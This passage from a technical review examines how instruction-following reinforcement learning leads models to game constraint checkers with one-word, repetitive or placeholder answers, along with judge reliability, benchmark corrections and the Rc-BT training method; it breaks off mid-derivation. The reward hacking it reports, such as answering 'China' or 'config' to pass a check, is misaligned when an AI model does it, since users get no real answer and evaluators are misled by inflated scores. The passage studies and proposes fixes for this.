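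The formula shows what is missing, but it does not define a good answer, because taken literally it would favour the one-word answer "Shield". An answer's log-likelihood is a sum over its tokens, so long answers have very low totals. A 200-token explanation averaging −1.5 per token totals −300, while "Shield" would total about −14 even if it were a one-in-a-million reply. Yoon and colleagues remove the advantage of short answers by using the average per token. By that measure, the answers of Alibaba's small model Qwen3-1.7B went from −1.50 before IF-RLVR to −5.91 after it, which means that the typical probability of a token, given only the request, fell from 22% to 0.3%.

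The drift penalty could in principle supply what the reward lacks, because it keeps the model close to a frozen copy that did try to answer requests. With a penalty coefficient $\beta$, the ideal end point of training is a model that gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,c)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

Yoon and colleagues set the penalty weight $\beta$ to 0.001. At that value, one point of reward offsets a difference of 1,000 in log-likelihood. The total log-likelihood of a typical answer is only about −730 (485 tokens at −1.50 each). Raising $\beta$ to 0.05 kept Qwen3-1.7B's answer quality at its original level but prevented nearly all of the learning, with compliance rising only from 22.22% to 23.00%.

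### Results in five model settings

Yoon and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and Tülu 3 8B on 95,373 public IF-RLVR prompts, each with one to five constraints. They used each Qwen3 model with and without written reasoning before the answer, for five settings in total. They then measured compliance on IFBench and had GPT-5.6 Sol rate answer quality from 1 to 10.

| | Before IF-RLVR | After IF-RLVR |
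|---|---|---|
| Compliance, average of five settings | 26.98% | 44.93% |
| Quality, average of five settings | 4.51 | 2.96 |
| Compliance, Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning | 22.22% | 41.44% |
| Quality, Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning | 3.98 | 2.16 |
| Answer length, Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning | 485 tokens | 152 tokens |

Compliance rose and quality fell in every setting. The models neglected the request even under IFBench's constraints, none of which had appeared in training, so they had not merely memorised empty answers to particular constraints.

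The effect was worse for harder constraints. Before training, the models struggled most with rules about individual words, such as a ban on neighbouring words with the same first letter. With training, compliance rose most and quality fell most on these word-level constraints, and the outputs became markedly shorter.

Some of this loss is unavoidable. If every word must start with the next letter of the alphabet, even a skilled writer will produce a poor summary. IFBench also includes a constraint that tells the model to output one given sentence and ignore all other requests, and an answer that obeys it deserves a low quality rating. Yoon and colleagues' comparison of individual prompts helps to separate unavoidable loss from neglect of quality. Quality fell by an average of 2.05 points where the model failed the check before training and passed it afterwards, and by 1.26 points where it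 passed both times. The constraints cannot explain the second drop, because the model had already met them with better answers before training.

One of those prompts asks for an explanation of a Python function, with no word used more than five times. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B wrote three sentences that passed the check and scored 7 out of 10 for quality. After IF-RLVR, it wrote only "config", which also passed but scored 1 for quality.

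The damage extends to benchmarks that test more than the training constraints. Yoon and colleagues ran three of these, in which language models judge answers against detailed criteria. IF-RLVR raised only 14 of the 45 scores across the five settings. The Utility score, which covers whether answers are useful and factually correct, fell by 8 to 10 points in the three settings without written reasoning, but by only 4.0 and 0.7 points in the two with it. Qwen3-4B with reasoning also accounts for six of the 14 improvements. Reasoning may help a model find an answer that satisfies both the request and the constraints, so that it has less to gain from an empty answer, but two reasoning models are too few to establish this.

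### From 114 words to 18

In *LIFT*, an AI21 Labs paper unrelated to Length-Instruction Fine-Tuning, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest record of answers shrinking during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain with GRPO, giving each answer a reward of 1 if it met every constraint and 1/256 otherwise. Every 10 steps, they collected 200 answers to prompts held back from training.

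| Training step | Median answer length | Answers under 30 words that scored at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 114 words | Not stated |
| 180 | 28.5 words | 28.5% |
| 390 | 18 words | 38% |

One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911–1912 revolution, with no word repeated more than four times. The model's whole answer was "China", and it received the full reward. The constraint allowed a better answer, because a writer can easily produce a paragraph or two before using any word a fifth time.

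At step 180, at least a fifth of the answers were short and still failed. Half had 28.5 words or fewer, but only 28.5% of all answers were both under 30 words and high-scoring. Some constraints, such as a keyword in the fourth sentence, require a certain amount of text, so a one-word answer cannot satisfy them.

Some empty answers were long. When asked how many solutions an equation has and told to nest quotation marks at least three levels deep, the model wrote a string of quotation marks around rising numbers, continuing to 427. It never gave the number of solutions but still received the full reward. By step 390, Goldstein and colleagues were also finding empty section headings and long repetitions of a single phrase.

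The control was the same model trained on LIFT-Train, whose reward includes content, and its median response length stayed between 389 and 533.5 words. The LIFT-Train prompts ask for whole documents, so longer answers are partly to be expected.

Shorter responses did little obvious harm to the usual benchmark scores. At step 180, when the median length had already fallen to 28.5 words, the IFTrain model had gained 5.2 points on IFEval and 16.0 on IFBench. It had lost 1.8 and 0.8 points on two broader benchmarks that also judge content. Those losses look small beside the drop in length, so even these benchmarks may miss much of the problem.

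Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe similar shortcuts in *IFDecorator*. For example, when a user requests a blog post title in double angle brackets, a model can pass the format check by writing the word "title" in the brackets instead of inventing one. They describe four common patterns: copied placeholders, lists of dummy items, trivial repetition such as "p p p", and section markers with nothing between them. To measure how often this happens, they wrote trap prompts that invite a shortcut and kept them out of training. A model trained without an added check on the user's intent took a shortcut on 14.53% of the traps. The reward in that experiment already included some language model judgements of qualities such as style and coherence, so adding a judge does not help much unless it also considers whether the answer does what the user asked.

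### Why answers shrink without an upper limit

Most of the constraints in these runs set no maximum length, but many are easier to meet in a shorter answer. A ban on full stops, for example, applies to every sentence, so each additional sentence is another chance to break it. Eleven of the 29 IFTrain constraints work this way, including bans on a particular keyword and on repeated words, and a rule that every word must be in square brackets.

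If each word has a small probability $p$ of breaking a rule, independently of the others, an answer of $L$ words passes with probability

$$P(\text{pass})=(1-p)^L.$$

The next table uses an invented figure, $p=0.01$. The lengths are the medians from Goldstein and colleagues' run, with 28.5 rounded down to 28, plus a one-word answer for comparison.

| Words in the answer | Chance of passing one rule | Chance of passing three such rules |
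|---|---|---|
| 114 | 32% | 3% |
| 28 | 75% | 43% |
| 18 | 83% | 58% |
| 1 | 99% | 97% |

Under these assumptions, a model that only wrote shorter answers, without getting better at following the rules, would raise its pass rate on one rule from 32% to 83%. Brevity helps even more when a prompt has more rules. Real constraints are less regular. A four-word answer cannot break a rule against using any word more than four times, but an ordinary 150-word text probably will, because "the" alone makes up about one word in twenty of normal English.

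If this explanation is right, answers should shrink most under rules that apply to every word, and Yoon and colleagues found that answers did become markedly shorter under word-level constraints. Those constraints are also the hardest, so it is hard to separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of having more chances to fail.

When a constraint instead requires something to appear, the simplest passing answer contains only the required material. If there is also a minimum length, the model can reach it by repeating that material. Pyatkin and colleagues give an example in which a user asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise its profit. The user also asks for at least 972 words, several unrelated keywords and at least six highlighted sections. The model's output repeats the keywords in bold and never mentions the flowers. The same training can therefore produce very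 short answers under prohibitions and over-generation under lower limits.

A single upper limit encourages brevity less than these mixtures do. Under "180 words or less", the first 180 words cannot break the limit, so a model that already leaves a sensible margin gains almost nothing by shortening its answer further. A ban on repeated words favours much shorter answers because each added word might break it. The fall to 18 words in the IFTrain run is therefore poor evidence of how short answers would become if a model trained only on a generous upper limit.

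GRPO averages over each answer's tokens, which favours short passing answers and may add to the pressure to shorten. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) points out that the same averaging softens the penalty on each token of a long failing answer, which favours long answers when the model fails. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the two effects roughly balance in GRPO and have little influence on training, although a model with a high success rate should still drift towards shorter answers. The averaging is therefore more likely to strengthen the shrinkage than to start it.

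### OLMo 3 before and after reinforcement learning

The experiments so far trained models on rewards from checkers alone, whereas released models usually learn from a mixture of rewards. Researchers can look for the same pattern in the OLMo 3 family, because the Allen Institute for AI publishes each model as it was before and after reinforcement learning. Yoon and colleagues compared three such pairs on IFBench. In all three, the later version complied more often and gave worse answers, and its answers were less likely given the request alone.

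According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the institute's technical report, IF-RLVR prompts made up 29% of the reinforcement learning data for the "Think" models, which reason before answering, and 22% for the "Instruct" models, which do not. The rest was mathematics, code and general chat. A language model scored the chat answers for quality. The developers also tried a length checker but dropped it because it did not help on their benchmarks. The report gives scores for each stage of training, including AlpacaEval 2 win rates, which show how the models handle requests without added constraints.

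| Model | IFBench, before and after | AlpacaEval 2, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 28.3 → 41.6 | 50.6 → 52.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 29.3 → 32.3 | 43.3 → 40.9 |
| OLMo 3 32B Think | 34.4 → 47.6 | 78.6 → 74.2 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Think (longer training) | 34.4 → 68.1 | 78.6 → 69.1 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct | 36.3 → 39.7 | 69.7 → 59.8 |

AlpacaEval win rates fell in four of the five models, but not in proportion to the gains in compliance. The 32B Instruct model lost the most, 9.9 points, and gained only 3.4 on IFBench. The 7B Think model gained 13.3 on IFBench, and its win rate did not fall. Other parts of the mixture, such as the large share of mathematics, could have caused some of the losses.

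The two 32B Think models give a closer comparison because they come from the same run, at steps 750 and 2,300. Between those steps, the IFBench score rose by another 20.5 points and the AlpacaEval score fell by another 5.1. Scores on most other benchmarks improved or barely changed, so a general decline does not explain the drop in AlpacaEval.

A smaller experiment on a 7B Think model provides the report's best evidence that checker rewards contribute to the loss. When the developers trained the model only on IFEval constraints, its AlpacaEval scores fell as its IFEval scores rose. Trained on the full mixture instead, it reached a similar IFEval score and kept its AlpacaEval score high. The developers credit the language model that scored the chat answers for this, though the mixture also reduced the share of training on constraints.

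## What compliance scores hide when models are evaluated

The losses in the OLMo 3 models are visible because the Allen Institute published AlpacaEval win rates beside its IFBench scores. The IFBench scores alone show steady improvement. IFBench uses the same kind of checker that supplies the reward in IF-RLVR, so an empty answer that gets the full reward in training also gets full marks in the test. A model that learns to meet the constraints while neglecting the rest of the request therefore rises in the rankings.

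### Who publishes compliance scores alone

According to Yoon and colleagues, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis and several technical reports on frontier models use only IFBench compliance to assess instruction following. Under its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis runs each of 294 prompts five times and applies the official IFBench checkers in a "loose" mode, which also checks variants of each answer, such as the text without its first or last line. The score is the share of answers that pass, and no person or model rates their content.

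Grok 4.3 leads Artificial Analysis' public leaderboard, *IFBench Benchmark*, with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. That lead is about six answers out of 1,470, and the scores don't measure whether any of those answers served the request. Artificial Analysis has dropped IFBench from its overall Intelligence Index but still runs it on new models. Developers publish the same kind of score. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a report on a model meant to run on personal devices, gives its IFBench result as a mean pass rate over 294 tasks.

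### Frontier models on IFBench

Yoon and colleagues gave frontier models the IFBench prompts twice, once with the constraints and once with the request alone, to see what compliance scores leave out. Checkers measured compliance. Three judge models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated how well each answer served the request, and the researchers averaged their ratings.

Every model in the comparison did well on the requests without constraints, so none lacked the ability to answer. Adding the constraints lowered quality, most of all in the models with the highest compliance. Across models, higher compliance tended to go with lower quality. Models whose developers had used reinforcement learning for instruction following, such as NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4, tended to have high compliance and low quality.

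In this experiment, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which counts as a success on a compliance leaderboard despite the fall from 9.33 to 2.00.

The pattern across models is weaker evidence of gaming than this single case, because it could appear even if no model gamed anything. Suppose that meeting a constraint lowers quality by 3 points even without gaming, and that ignoring it doesn't affect quality. A model that complies on 80% of prompts then loses 2.4 points on average, while one that complies on 30% loses 0.9. The first model's drop is larger only because it complies more often. Comparing quality among compliant answers only would remove much of this effect. Yoon and colleagues did this for the small models they trained and found that quality fell even on prompts the model had already passed before training. Their frontier results, however, are averages over all prompts.

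### When a constraint must cost quality

A defender of the frontier models could also blame the constraints, since a tight constraint leaves less room for a good answer. Tight word limits do have this effect. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) asked eight models 28 contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment, under upper limits from 50 to 1,000 words. They checked each answer against a list of the main arguments on both sides. Every model covered a smaller share of the arguments as the limit tightened. Only 13 to 22% of the arguments appeared reliably at every limit from 200 words down to 50.

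The objection is stronger for IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that its constraints may seem "unnatural or contrived", so some of them probably reduce quality more than an ordinary word limit would. The judges' instructions add to the apparent loss. Judges must rate the answer to the request alone, and one criterion is depth, meaning thorough coverage with enough detail, so an answer loses marks for being brief even when the user demanded brevity.

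A comparison with a good compliant answer separates the constraint's share of the drop from the model's. With $Q$ for quality,

$$Q_{\text{free}}-Q_{\text{answer}}=\underbrace{(Q_{\text{free}}-Q_{\text{reference}})}_{\text{cost of the constraint}}+\underbrace{(Q_{\text{reference}}-Q_{\text{answer}})}_{\text{avoidable loss}}.$$

Here $Q_{\text{free}}$ is the quality of the unconstrained answer and $Q_{\text{reference}}$ is the quality of the good compliant answer. In the DeepSeek case, quality drops by 7.33 points in total. If a good explanation containing exactly five numbers would have scored 8, for example, the constraint accounts for 1.33 of those points and the model for the other 6.

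In another of Yoon and colleagues' examples, a user wants a list defining preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. A model trained with IF-RLVR wrote only the four words, each preceded by "!?!?". Its answer passed the check but scored 1 out of 10. The same starting model, trained with a different reward, added a definition after each marker. That answer also passed and scored 6, so the constraint evidently left room for definitions.

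*UNSPECIFIC* (2026) studies models that meet constraints superficially, by copying them into an article. It measures real compliance using a short summary of the article, so a low score could reflect the summary's shortness. To check this, the researchers had models write short articles directly. With Llama-3 8B, these scored much higher than the summaries on news and stories, so most of the shortfall came from superficial compliance rather than length. The difference was smaller with GPT-5 Mini.

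For upper limits, AlpacaEval-LI uses the shortest of three strong models' answers as the reference and sets the limit to its length. The model that wrote the reference had no limit, so the reference shows that an answer of that quality fits in the space. The limit therefore cannot explain a loss to the reference, although a judge that favours detail may still mark down a shorter answer. The 2024 results in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* also show that a model's compliance ranking has little to do with the quality of its answers. The last column, which is not in the paper, divides the win rate by the share of answers within the limit.

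| Model | Answers over the limit | Win rate | Wins among compliant answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 7.0% | 22.5% | 24% |
| Llama3-70B-Instruct | 10.2% | 38.5% | 43% |
| Mistral Large | 17.6% | 28.8% | 35% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 37.0% | 32.9% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 39.0% | 35.7% | 59% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 49.3% | 29.2% | 58% |

Compliance puts Llama3-8B-Instruct first, but its compliant answers were the worst of the six. It was not gaming the limit, since its answers averaged 145 words; it was a weaker model. GPT-4o's compliant answers beat the reference more often than not while being no longer than it. (GPT-4 was the judge, which may have favoured the GPT-4 models, and the requests on which a model complied may have been the easier ones.)

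This kind of reference works only when the limit is long enough for a strong model's natural answer. When Yuan and colleagues cut the limits to a tenth, the original references no longer fit, and a fair test would have needed new ones written to the shorter limits. For IFBench, an evaluator could use the best-rated compliant answer to each prompt, from all the models tested, as the reference.

### How reliable the judges are

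Any measure of quality at this scale depends on a judge model, and judge models make mistakes. Goldstein and colleagues at AI21 tested theirs against human annotators on 305 cases in which a section of a document was supposed to meet a content requirement, such as discussing the history of a painting. The annotators found that 227 sections met their requirement and 78 did not. Judge models then answered the same question, once with only the relevant passage and once with the full prompt and the whole document.

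The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of a judge's F1 scores on the two verdicts. Each F1 score combines how often the judge was right when it gave that verdict with the share of the true cases it found. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that accepted all 305 sections would score 0.43.

| Judge | Text it read | Good sections accepted (of 227) | Bad sections accepted (of 78) | Macro-F1 |
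|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | Relevant passage | 221 | 45 | 0.730 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Whole document | 224 | 68 | 0.541 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Relevant passage | 131 | 29 | 0.558 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Whole document | 205 | 74 | 0.444 |

Even the best judge accepted more than half of the bad sections, and both judges accepted nearly everything when given whole documents. Goldstein and colleagues conclude that a judge given a long text and one requirement mostly fails to find the relevant passage. If so, judges should have little trouble with a one-word answer, which they don't have to search, and more trouble with a long, padded one. Quality scores may therefore understate over-generation more than short bias.

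Judges do better on narrower questions. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan used Claude Haiku 4.5 to decide whether an answer asserted a particular argument, dismissed it or left it out. The judge's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.90 and 0.89 against two human annotators, whose kappa with each other was 0.85. The counts in the first row of the table above give a kappa of about 0.47. The tasks differ, and the AI21 sample may have been unusually hard because the researchers balanced it partly by an earlier judge's verdicts. But the gap suggests that evaluators will get more reliable results by asking whether an answer contains each of several specific points than by asking whether it is good.

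The ratings in the frontier experiment are of the broad kind, and all come from language models. Averaging three judges from different companies reduces the effect of any one judge's biases, but not of a bias toward detail that all three share. Such a bias could easily explain a half-point difference between two models, but not a fall from 9.33 to 2.00.

### Scores that correct for length

Some evaluations try to correct for the judge's preference for long answers. To compute its length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval fits a statistical model that predicts the judge's choices from several features, including the difference in length, and then predicts them again with the length term removed. If the correction worked perfectly, writing more or less would change a model's score only if the content also became better or worse.

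Yuan and colleagues' 2024 tests, which scaled LIFT's word limits, show that the correction was far from perfect. Llama3-8B-Instruct's corrected score ranged from 23% to 29% when only the limits changed, compared with 26.5% with no limit. At the best setting, it scored about as well as Mistral Medium. Some of the change may reflect real differences in quality, since answers of some lengths are more useful than others. Either way, a developer could have gained several points without further training by picking the right length instruction.

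A simpler correction, still in use, can reward short bias directly. OpenAI's HealthBench grades replies to 5,000 health conversations against criteria written by physicians. In the length-adjusted version that Artificial Analysis reports, each reply loses 2.99 percentage points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and gains the same amount for every 500 below. A one-word reply that met none of the criteria would therefore score almost 12%. Full answers score far higher, but the adjustment still favours a model that trims too much. Cutting a 2,000-character reply to 500 characters would raise its score as long as the cut lost fewer than 9 points for content. Artificial Analysis also publishes the unadjusted score and the average length, so readers can check whether a gain came from brevity.

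### Four answers to one request

A report on length-limited answers needs several measures, because each of them misses something. Take the vaccine prompt again, with its limit of 180 words, and four possible answers:

- The single word "Immunity".
- One sentence written nine times: "Vaccines protect a community because people who are immune are less likely to pass the disease on to others."
- 150 words of varied generalities that never explain anything, beginning "Vaccines are a subject that touches all of our lives".
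- A short but good explanation: "Vaccines train the immune system to fight a germ without causing the illness. People who are immune are less likely to catch it and pass it on, so each case infects fewer others. When enough people are immune, outbreaks die out. This protects newborns and patients with weak immune systems, who often cannot be vaccinated."

The reference is a good explanation that uses all 180 words. Repetition is the share of pairs of neighbouring words that are distinct, so a low figure means a repetitive text. The verdicts against the reference are what a sensible judge would probably decide, and the repetition figure for the generalities is assumed from ordinary prose. The other figures are exact counts.

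| Answer | Complies | Share of the limit used | Against the compliant reference | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Immunity" | Yes | 0.6% | Loses | No pairs to count |
| One sentence nine times (171 words) | Yes | 95% | Loses | 11% |
| Generalities (150 words) | Yes | 83% | Loses | About 97% |
| Short explanation (55 words) | Yes | 31% | Close | 98% |

All four answers get the same compliance score. The score would show that a 250-word answer broke the word limit, but it cannot distinguish the good explanation from the three useless ones.

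The share of the limit used is easy to compute and flags "Immunity" as too short. It doesn't detect the repeated sentence or the generalities, and it makes the short explanation look somewhat suspect. To know what counts as low, an evaluator needs figures from ordinary models. The eight that Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan tested used between 54% and 95% of a 200-word limit on average, whereas the LIFT-plus model that averaged 7 words used about 4% of its average limit. A low share is weaker evidence of short bias when the limit is generous. All eight models wrote more under a 1,000-word limit than with no limit. Grok 4, for example, wrote 181 words with no limit and 280 under the 1,000-word limit, though that was only 28% of the limit. Dividing by the model's usual length, whenever that is shorter than the limit, would avoid mistaking such a result for short bias.

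Counting distinct word pairs detects repeated sentences but not generalities. Yoon and colleagues applied this measure to tokens instead of words in a training run that drifted into repetition. The share of distinct pairs fell from 0.713 to 0.177, and the average answer grew from 485 tokens to 1,677. Over the same run, compliance on IFBench rose from 22.22% to 36.78%, so the model would have seemed much better if ranked by compliance. The measure should only be compared between texts of similar length, because any long text reuses common pairs such as "of the".

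Only the comparison with the reference catches all three useless answers, but it takes the most work and is the least certain measure. It can also be unfair to the short explanation, which is less than a third as long as the reference. A second reference of about 55 words would show whether that answer is poor or merely brief. A loss to the reference also doesn't show what went wrong, so the two easily computed counts are worth reporting beside it.

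When the limit is a minimum, such as "180 words or more", the same measures apply, except that a 2,000-word answer, at 11 times the required length, is a warning sign only if the request did not call for a long text. Padding is hard to detect when it restates a few points in new words, because it passes the repetition count and may get past a judge reading the whole text. A checklist like Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's would help detect it. If a 2,000-word answer covers the same four points as a 200-word one, the other 1,800 words are probably padding.

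## Comparing one answer under two prompts to keep the request in view

Better measures can detect short bias and padding, but preventing them requires a change in training. In LIFT-plus, a model learns to choose between two answers of different lengths to the same prompt, so it can choose by length alone. Cai and colleagues propose the response-conditioned Bradley-Terry model (Rc-BT), which instead compares one answer under two prompts. They use it to train reward models (Rc-RM) and the models that write answers (Rc-DPO).

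### A limit the answer breaks and a limit it meets

Each ordinary preference pair supplies two new comparisons. The preferred answer $y_w$ appears under the plain request $x$ and under $x_b$, the same request with a length instruction that the answer breaks. It should score higher under the plain request:

$$P(x \succ x_b \mid y_w)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x_b,y_w)\big).$$

The rejected answer $y_l$ appears under the plain request and under $x_m$, the request with a length instruction that the answer meets. It should score higher with the instruction:

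$$P(x_m \succ x \mid y_l)=\sigma\big(r(x_m,y_l)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Suppose a rater preferred a 250-word explanation to a 150-word one for the vaccine request, but preferred a 120-word answer to a 200-word one for another request.

| Answer | Rater's verdict | Length instruction | Prompt that should score higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 words | Preferred | 180 words or less (broken) | Request alone |
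| 150 words | Rejected | 180 words or less (met) | Request with instruction |
| 120 words | Preferred | 160 words or more (broken) | Request alone |
| 200 words | Rejected | 160 words or more (met) | Request with instruction |

A word counter and a sentence template are enough to build these pairs. The loss for a reward model adds the two comparisons, with a constant $\lambda$ to set the weight of the met-limit pairs:

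$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x_b,y_w)\big)-\lambda\log\sigma\big(r(x_m,y_l)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Cai and colleagues train on these pairs together with the ordinary ones, which still show which of two answers the rater liked.

The broken-limit comparison is easy to justify because an answer that ignores part of the prompt serves the user less well. The met-limit comparison is more of a convention, since a 150-word explanation is no worse when nobody has set a limit, and a limit of 10,000 words should hardly change its score. The loss still rewards a large gap in both comparisons.

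### Why a preference for short answers no longer helps

LIFT's shortcut was a reward of $-c\cdot\text{len}(y)$, which scores an answer only by its length. On an Rc-BT pair, this reward gives both sides the same score because both contain the same answer. The gap between the scores is zero, so the loss stays at 0.69 however large $c$ becomes. Any other score that depends only on the answer, including one based on its quality, gives the same result.

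A rule that uses only the prompt doesn't work either. A learner that lowers the score whenever the prompt has a length instruction gets every pair right when the answer breaks the limit and every pair wrong when the answer meets it. To do well on both kinds of pair, it has to relate the instruction to the answer.

The simplest way to do that is to start with the answer's score on the plain request, then add a bonus for meeting the limit or subtract a penalty for breaking it. The next table applies this rule to three answers to the vaccine request, using invented scores.

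| Answer | Request alone | With "180 words or less", bonus or penalty of 2 | With "180 words or less", bonus or penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Immunity" (1 word) | −4 | −2 | 1 |
| Good explanation (150 words) | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Fuller explanation (250 words) | 3 | 1 | −2 |

When the prompt includes the word limit, the 150-word explanation scores highest at either penalty setting. "Immunity" gets the same bonus, so it stays six points behind. With the larger penalty, "Immunity" scores higher than the explanation that breaks the limit, but it can never outscore a better answer that also complies.

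The loss doesn't force a learner to give all compliant answers the same bonus. Short answers meet "or less" limits more often than long ones, so a learner could give shorter answers a larger bonus, and short bias would return. The test that moved a limit past both answers in a pair is evidence against this. Rc-RM's score gap returned to its starting value, as it should if both answers had received the same bonus.

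The request is also the same on both sides of every Rc-BT pair, so these pairs do not directly teach a model what makes an answer relevant. The model still has to learn that from the ordinary pairs. Rc-BT's advantage over LIFT is that it never trains the model to rank a worse answer above a better one, which LIFT's reversed pairs do.

### Reward models that pass both tests

Cai and colleagues compared Rc-RM with ordinary training and with ODIN, a method that tries to separate length from quality inside the reward model. The first three columns give accuracy on the quality test, and the last two on the length test.

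| Reward model | Quality: ordinary | Quality: ODIN | Quality: Rc-RM | Length: LIFT-plus | Length: Rc-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Base | 59.1% | 56.1% | 69.6% | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 60.8% | 63.6% | 71.5% | 86.5% | 84.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 54.3% | 60.9% | 70.7% | 84.9% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59.3% | 67.6% | 73.1% | 84.0% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 59.0% | 60.4% | 70.5% | 91.3% | 88.5% |
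| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.6% | 60.9% | 72.4% | 95.2% | 93.3% |

Rc-RM matched LIFT-plus on length and raised quality accuracy by 10 to 17 points over ordinary training, well outside the margin of error of about five points. These gains matter more than they may appear to, because about one label in ten on the quality test is doubtful. Rc-RM's scores stayed nearly level across rewrites of one answer at three lengths, unlike LIFT-plus's scores.

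The results were less clear-cut on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the model on which LIFT-plus behaved strangely. Rc-RM scored 80.1% on length and 72.1% on quality, only 1.6 points above ODIN and 3.2 above LIFT-plus.

The gains also shrank when the training data came from HH-RLHF instead of OpenAssistant. Quality accuracy rose by 2.6 points for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, 2.9 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 6.1 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Chance could explain the two smaller gains. Length accuracy was still 85 to 91%. Both tests were built from OpenAssistant answers, so part of the advantage in the main experiment may come from training and testing on similar text.

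Cai and colleagues say that Rc-BT roughly doubles the number of training pairs. Extra data alone cannot explain the improvement, because LIFT-plus also adds pairs and mostly left quality accuracy unchanged. A developer can also use fewer of the new pairs. With 40% of them, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct got 61% of the full gain in quality accuracy and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 64%.

The same construction worked for formatting. Cai and colleagues built LIFT-style and Rc-BT-style pairs from multiple-choice questions with format requirements. Across three models, Rc-BT picked the correct option more often than ordinary training did, raising accuracy by 3 to 7 points, while the LIFT-style pairs lowered it by 0.4 to 4 points.

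### Training with only half of the pairs

An ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method, shows that Rc-RM needs both kinds of pair. Each cell gives accuracy on the quality test, then on the length test.

| Reward model | Broken-limit pairs only | Met-limit pairs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Base | 55.6 / 36.2 | 58.8 / 45.8 | 69.6 / 86.2 |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 57.7 / 44.9 | 59.3 / 45.5 | 71.5 / 84.6 |
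| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 50.5 / 32.7 | 50.3 / 44.9 | 70.5 / 88.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52.1 / 33.7 | 58.5 / 37.2 | 72.4 / 93.3 |

A model trained only on broken-limit pairs can lower its loss by giving answers lower scores whenever the prompt has a length instruction. Cai and colleagues confirmed that this happened by adding instructions that the preferred answers met. The scores should have risen, but they consistently fell. They report a similar bias after training only on met-limit pairs, where a model can lower its loss by raising scores whenever there is a length instruction.

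This bias does not fully explain the length scores. Both answers in a length-test item share one prompt, so marking both down equally would leave accuracy near 50%. All eight scores are below 50%, four of them by more than 12 points, so some of these models favoured the answer that broke the limit. Cai and colleagues describe the scores as hovering around 50% and do not explain the lower ones.

They also tried keeping all the broken-limit pairs and adding met-limit pairs in steps of 10%. Length accuracy rose quickly until about 30% of the met-limit pairs had been added, then more slowly. Quality accuracy rose gradually.

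It is less obvious why pairs about length should improve judgements of quality. Cai and colleagues argue that a model that explicitly understands length no longer confuses it with quality. The design of the pairs suggests another possible cause. Every broken-limit pair contains an answer the rater preferred, and every met-limit pair contains one the rater rejected, so a model that can recognise the better answer can pick the winning prompt without checking the limit. Training on the pairs could therefore also teach it to judge quality, but only when both kinds are present, which fits the ablation. The high length scores show that the models learned to check limits as well. Adding preferred answers under limits they meet, and rejected answers under limits they break, would remove this clue and show how much it contributes.

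### Using the reward models in reinforcement learning

Cai and colleagues also used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct against reward models of two sizes. They tested the trained model on AlpacaEval requests without length instructions, again using GPT-4o to compare its answers with the starting model's.

| Reward model | Training of the reward model | Win ratio | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | Ordinary | 38.3% | 671 |
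| | ODIN | 41.6% | 343 |
| | Rc-RM | 44.1% | 308 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Ordinary | 40.3% | 597 |
| | ODIN | 45.0% | 336 |
| | Rc-RM | 49.3% | 277 |

Rc-RM more than halved the length of the answers and raised the win ratio by 6 and 9 points over ordinary reward models. Its leads of 2.5 and 4.2 points over ODIN could be due to chance. The test requests set no length limits, so the experiment provides evidence only about ordinary length bias.

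### From reward models to Rc-DPO

DPO replaces the reward with a ratio of probabilities, and Rc-DPO needs the equivalent for comparisons between prompts. The derivation has four steps:

1. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a model that picks high-reward answers to a given prompt without drifting far from its starting point. Rc-DPO imagines a model that picks high-reward prompts for a given answer, with the same kind of drift penalty.
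2. The best such model, $\pi^*$, satisfies $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(x\mid y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x\mid y)}+\beta\log Z(y)$, where $Z(y)$ is a constant for each answer.
3. Both prompts in a pair come with the same answer, so $Z(y)$ cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.
4. A language model reads the prompt before the answer and does not directly give the probability of a prompt given an answer. Bayes' rule replaces $\pi(x\mid y)$ with $\pi(x,y)/\pi(y)$, and $\pi(y)$ cancels for the same reason as $Z(y)$.

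This leaves the joint probability of prompt and answer. With the shorthand

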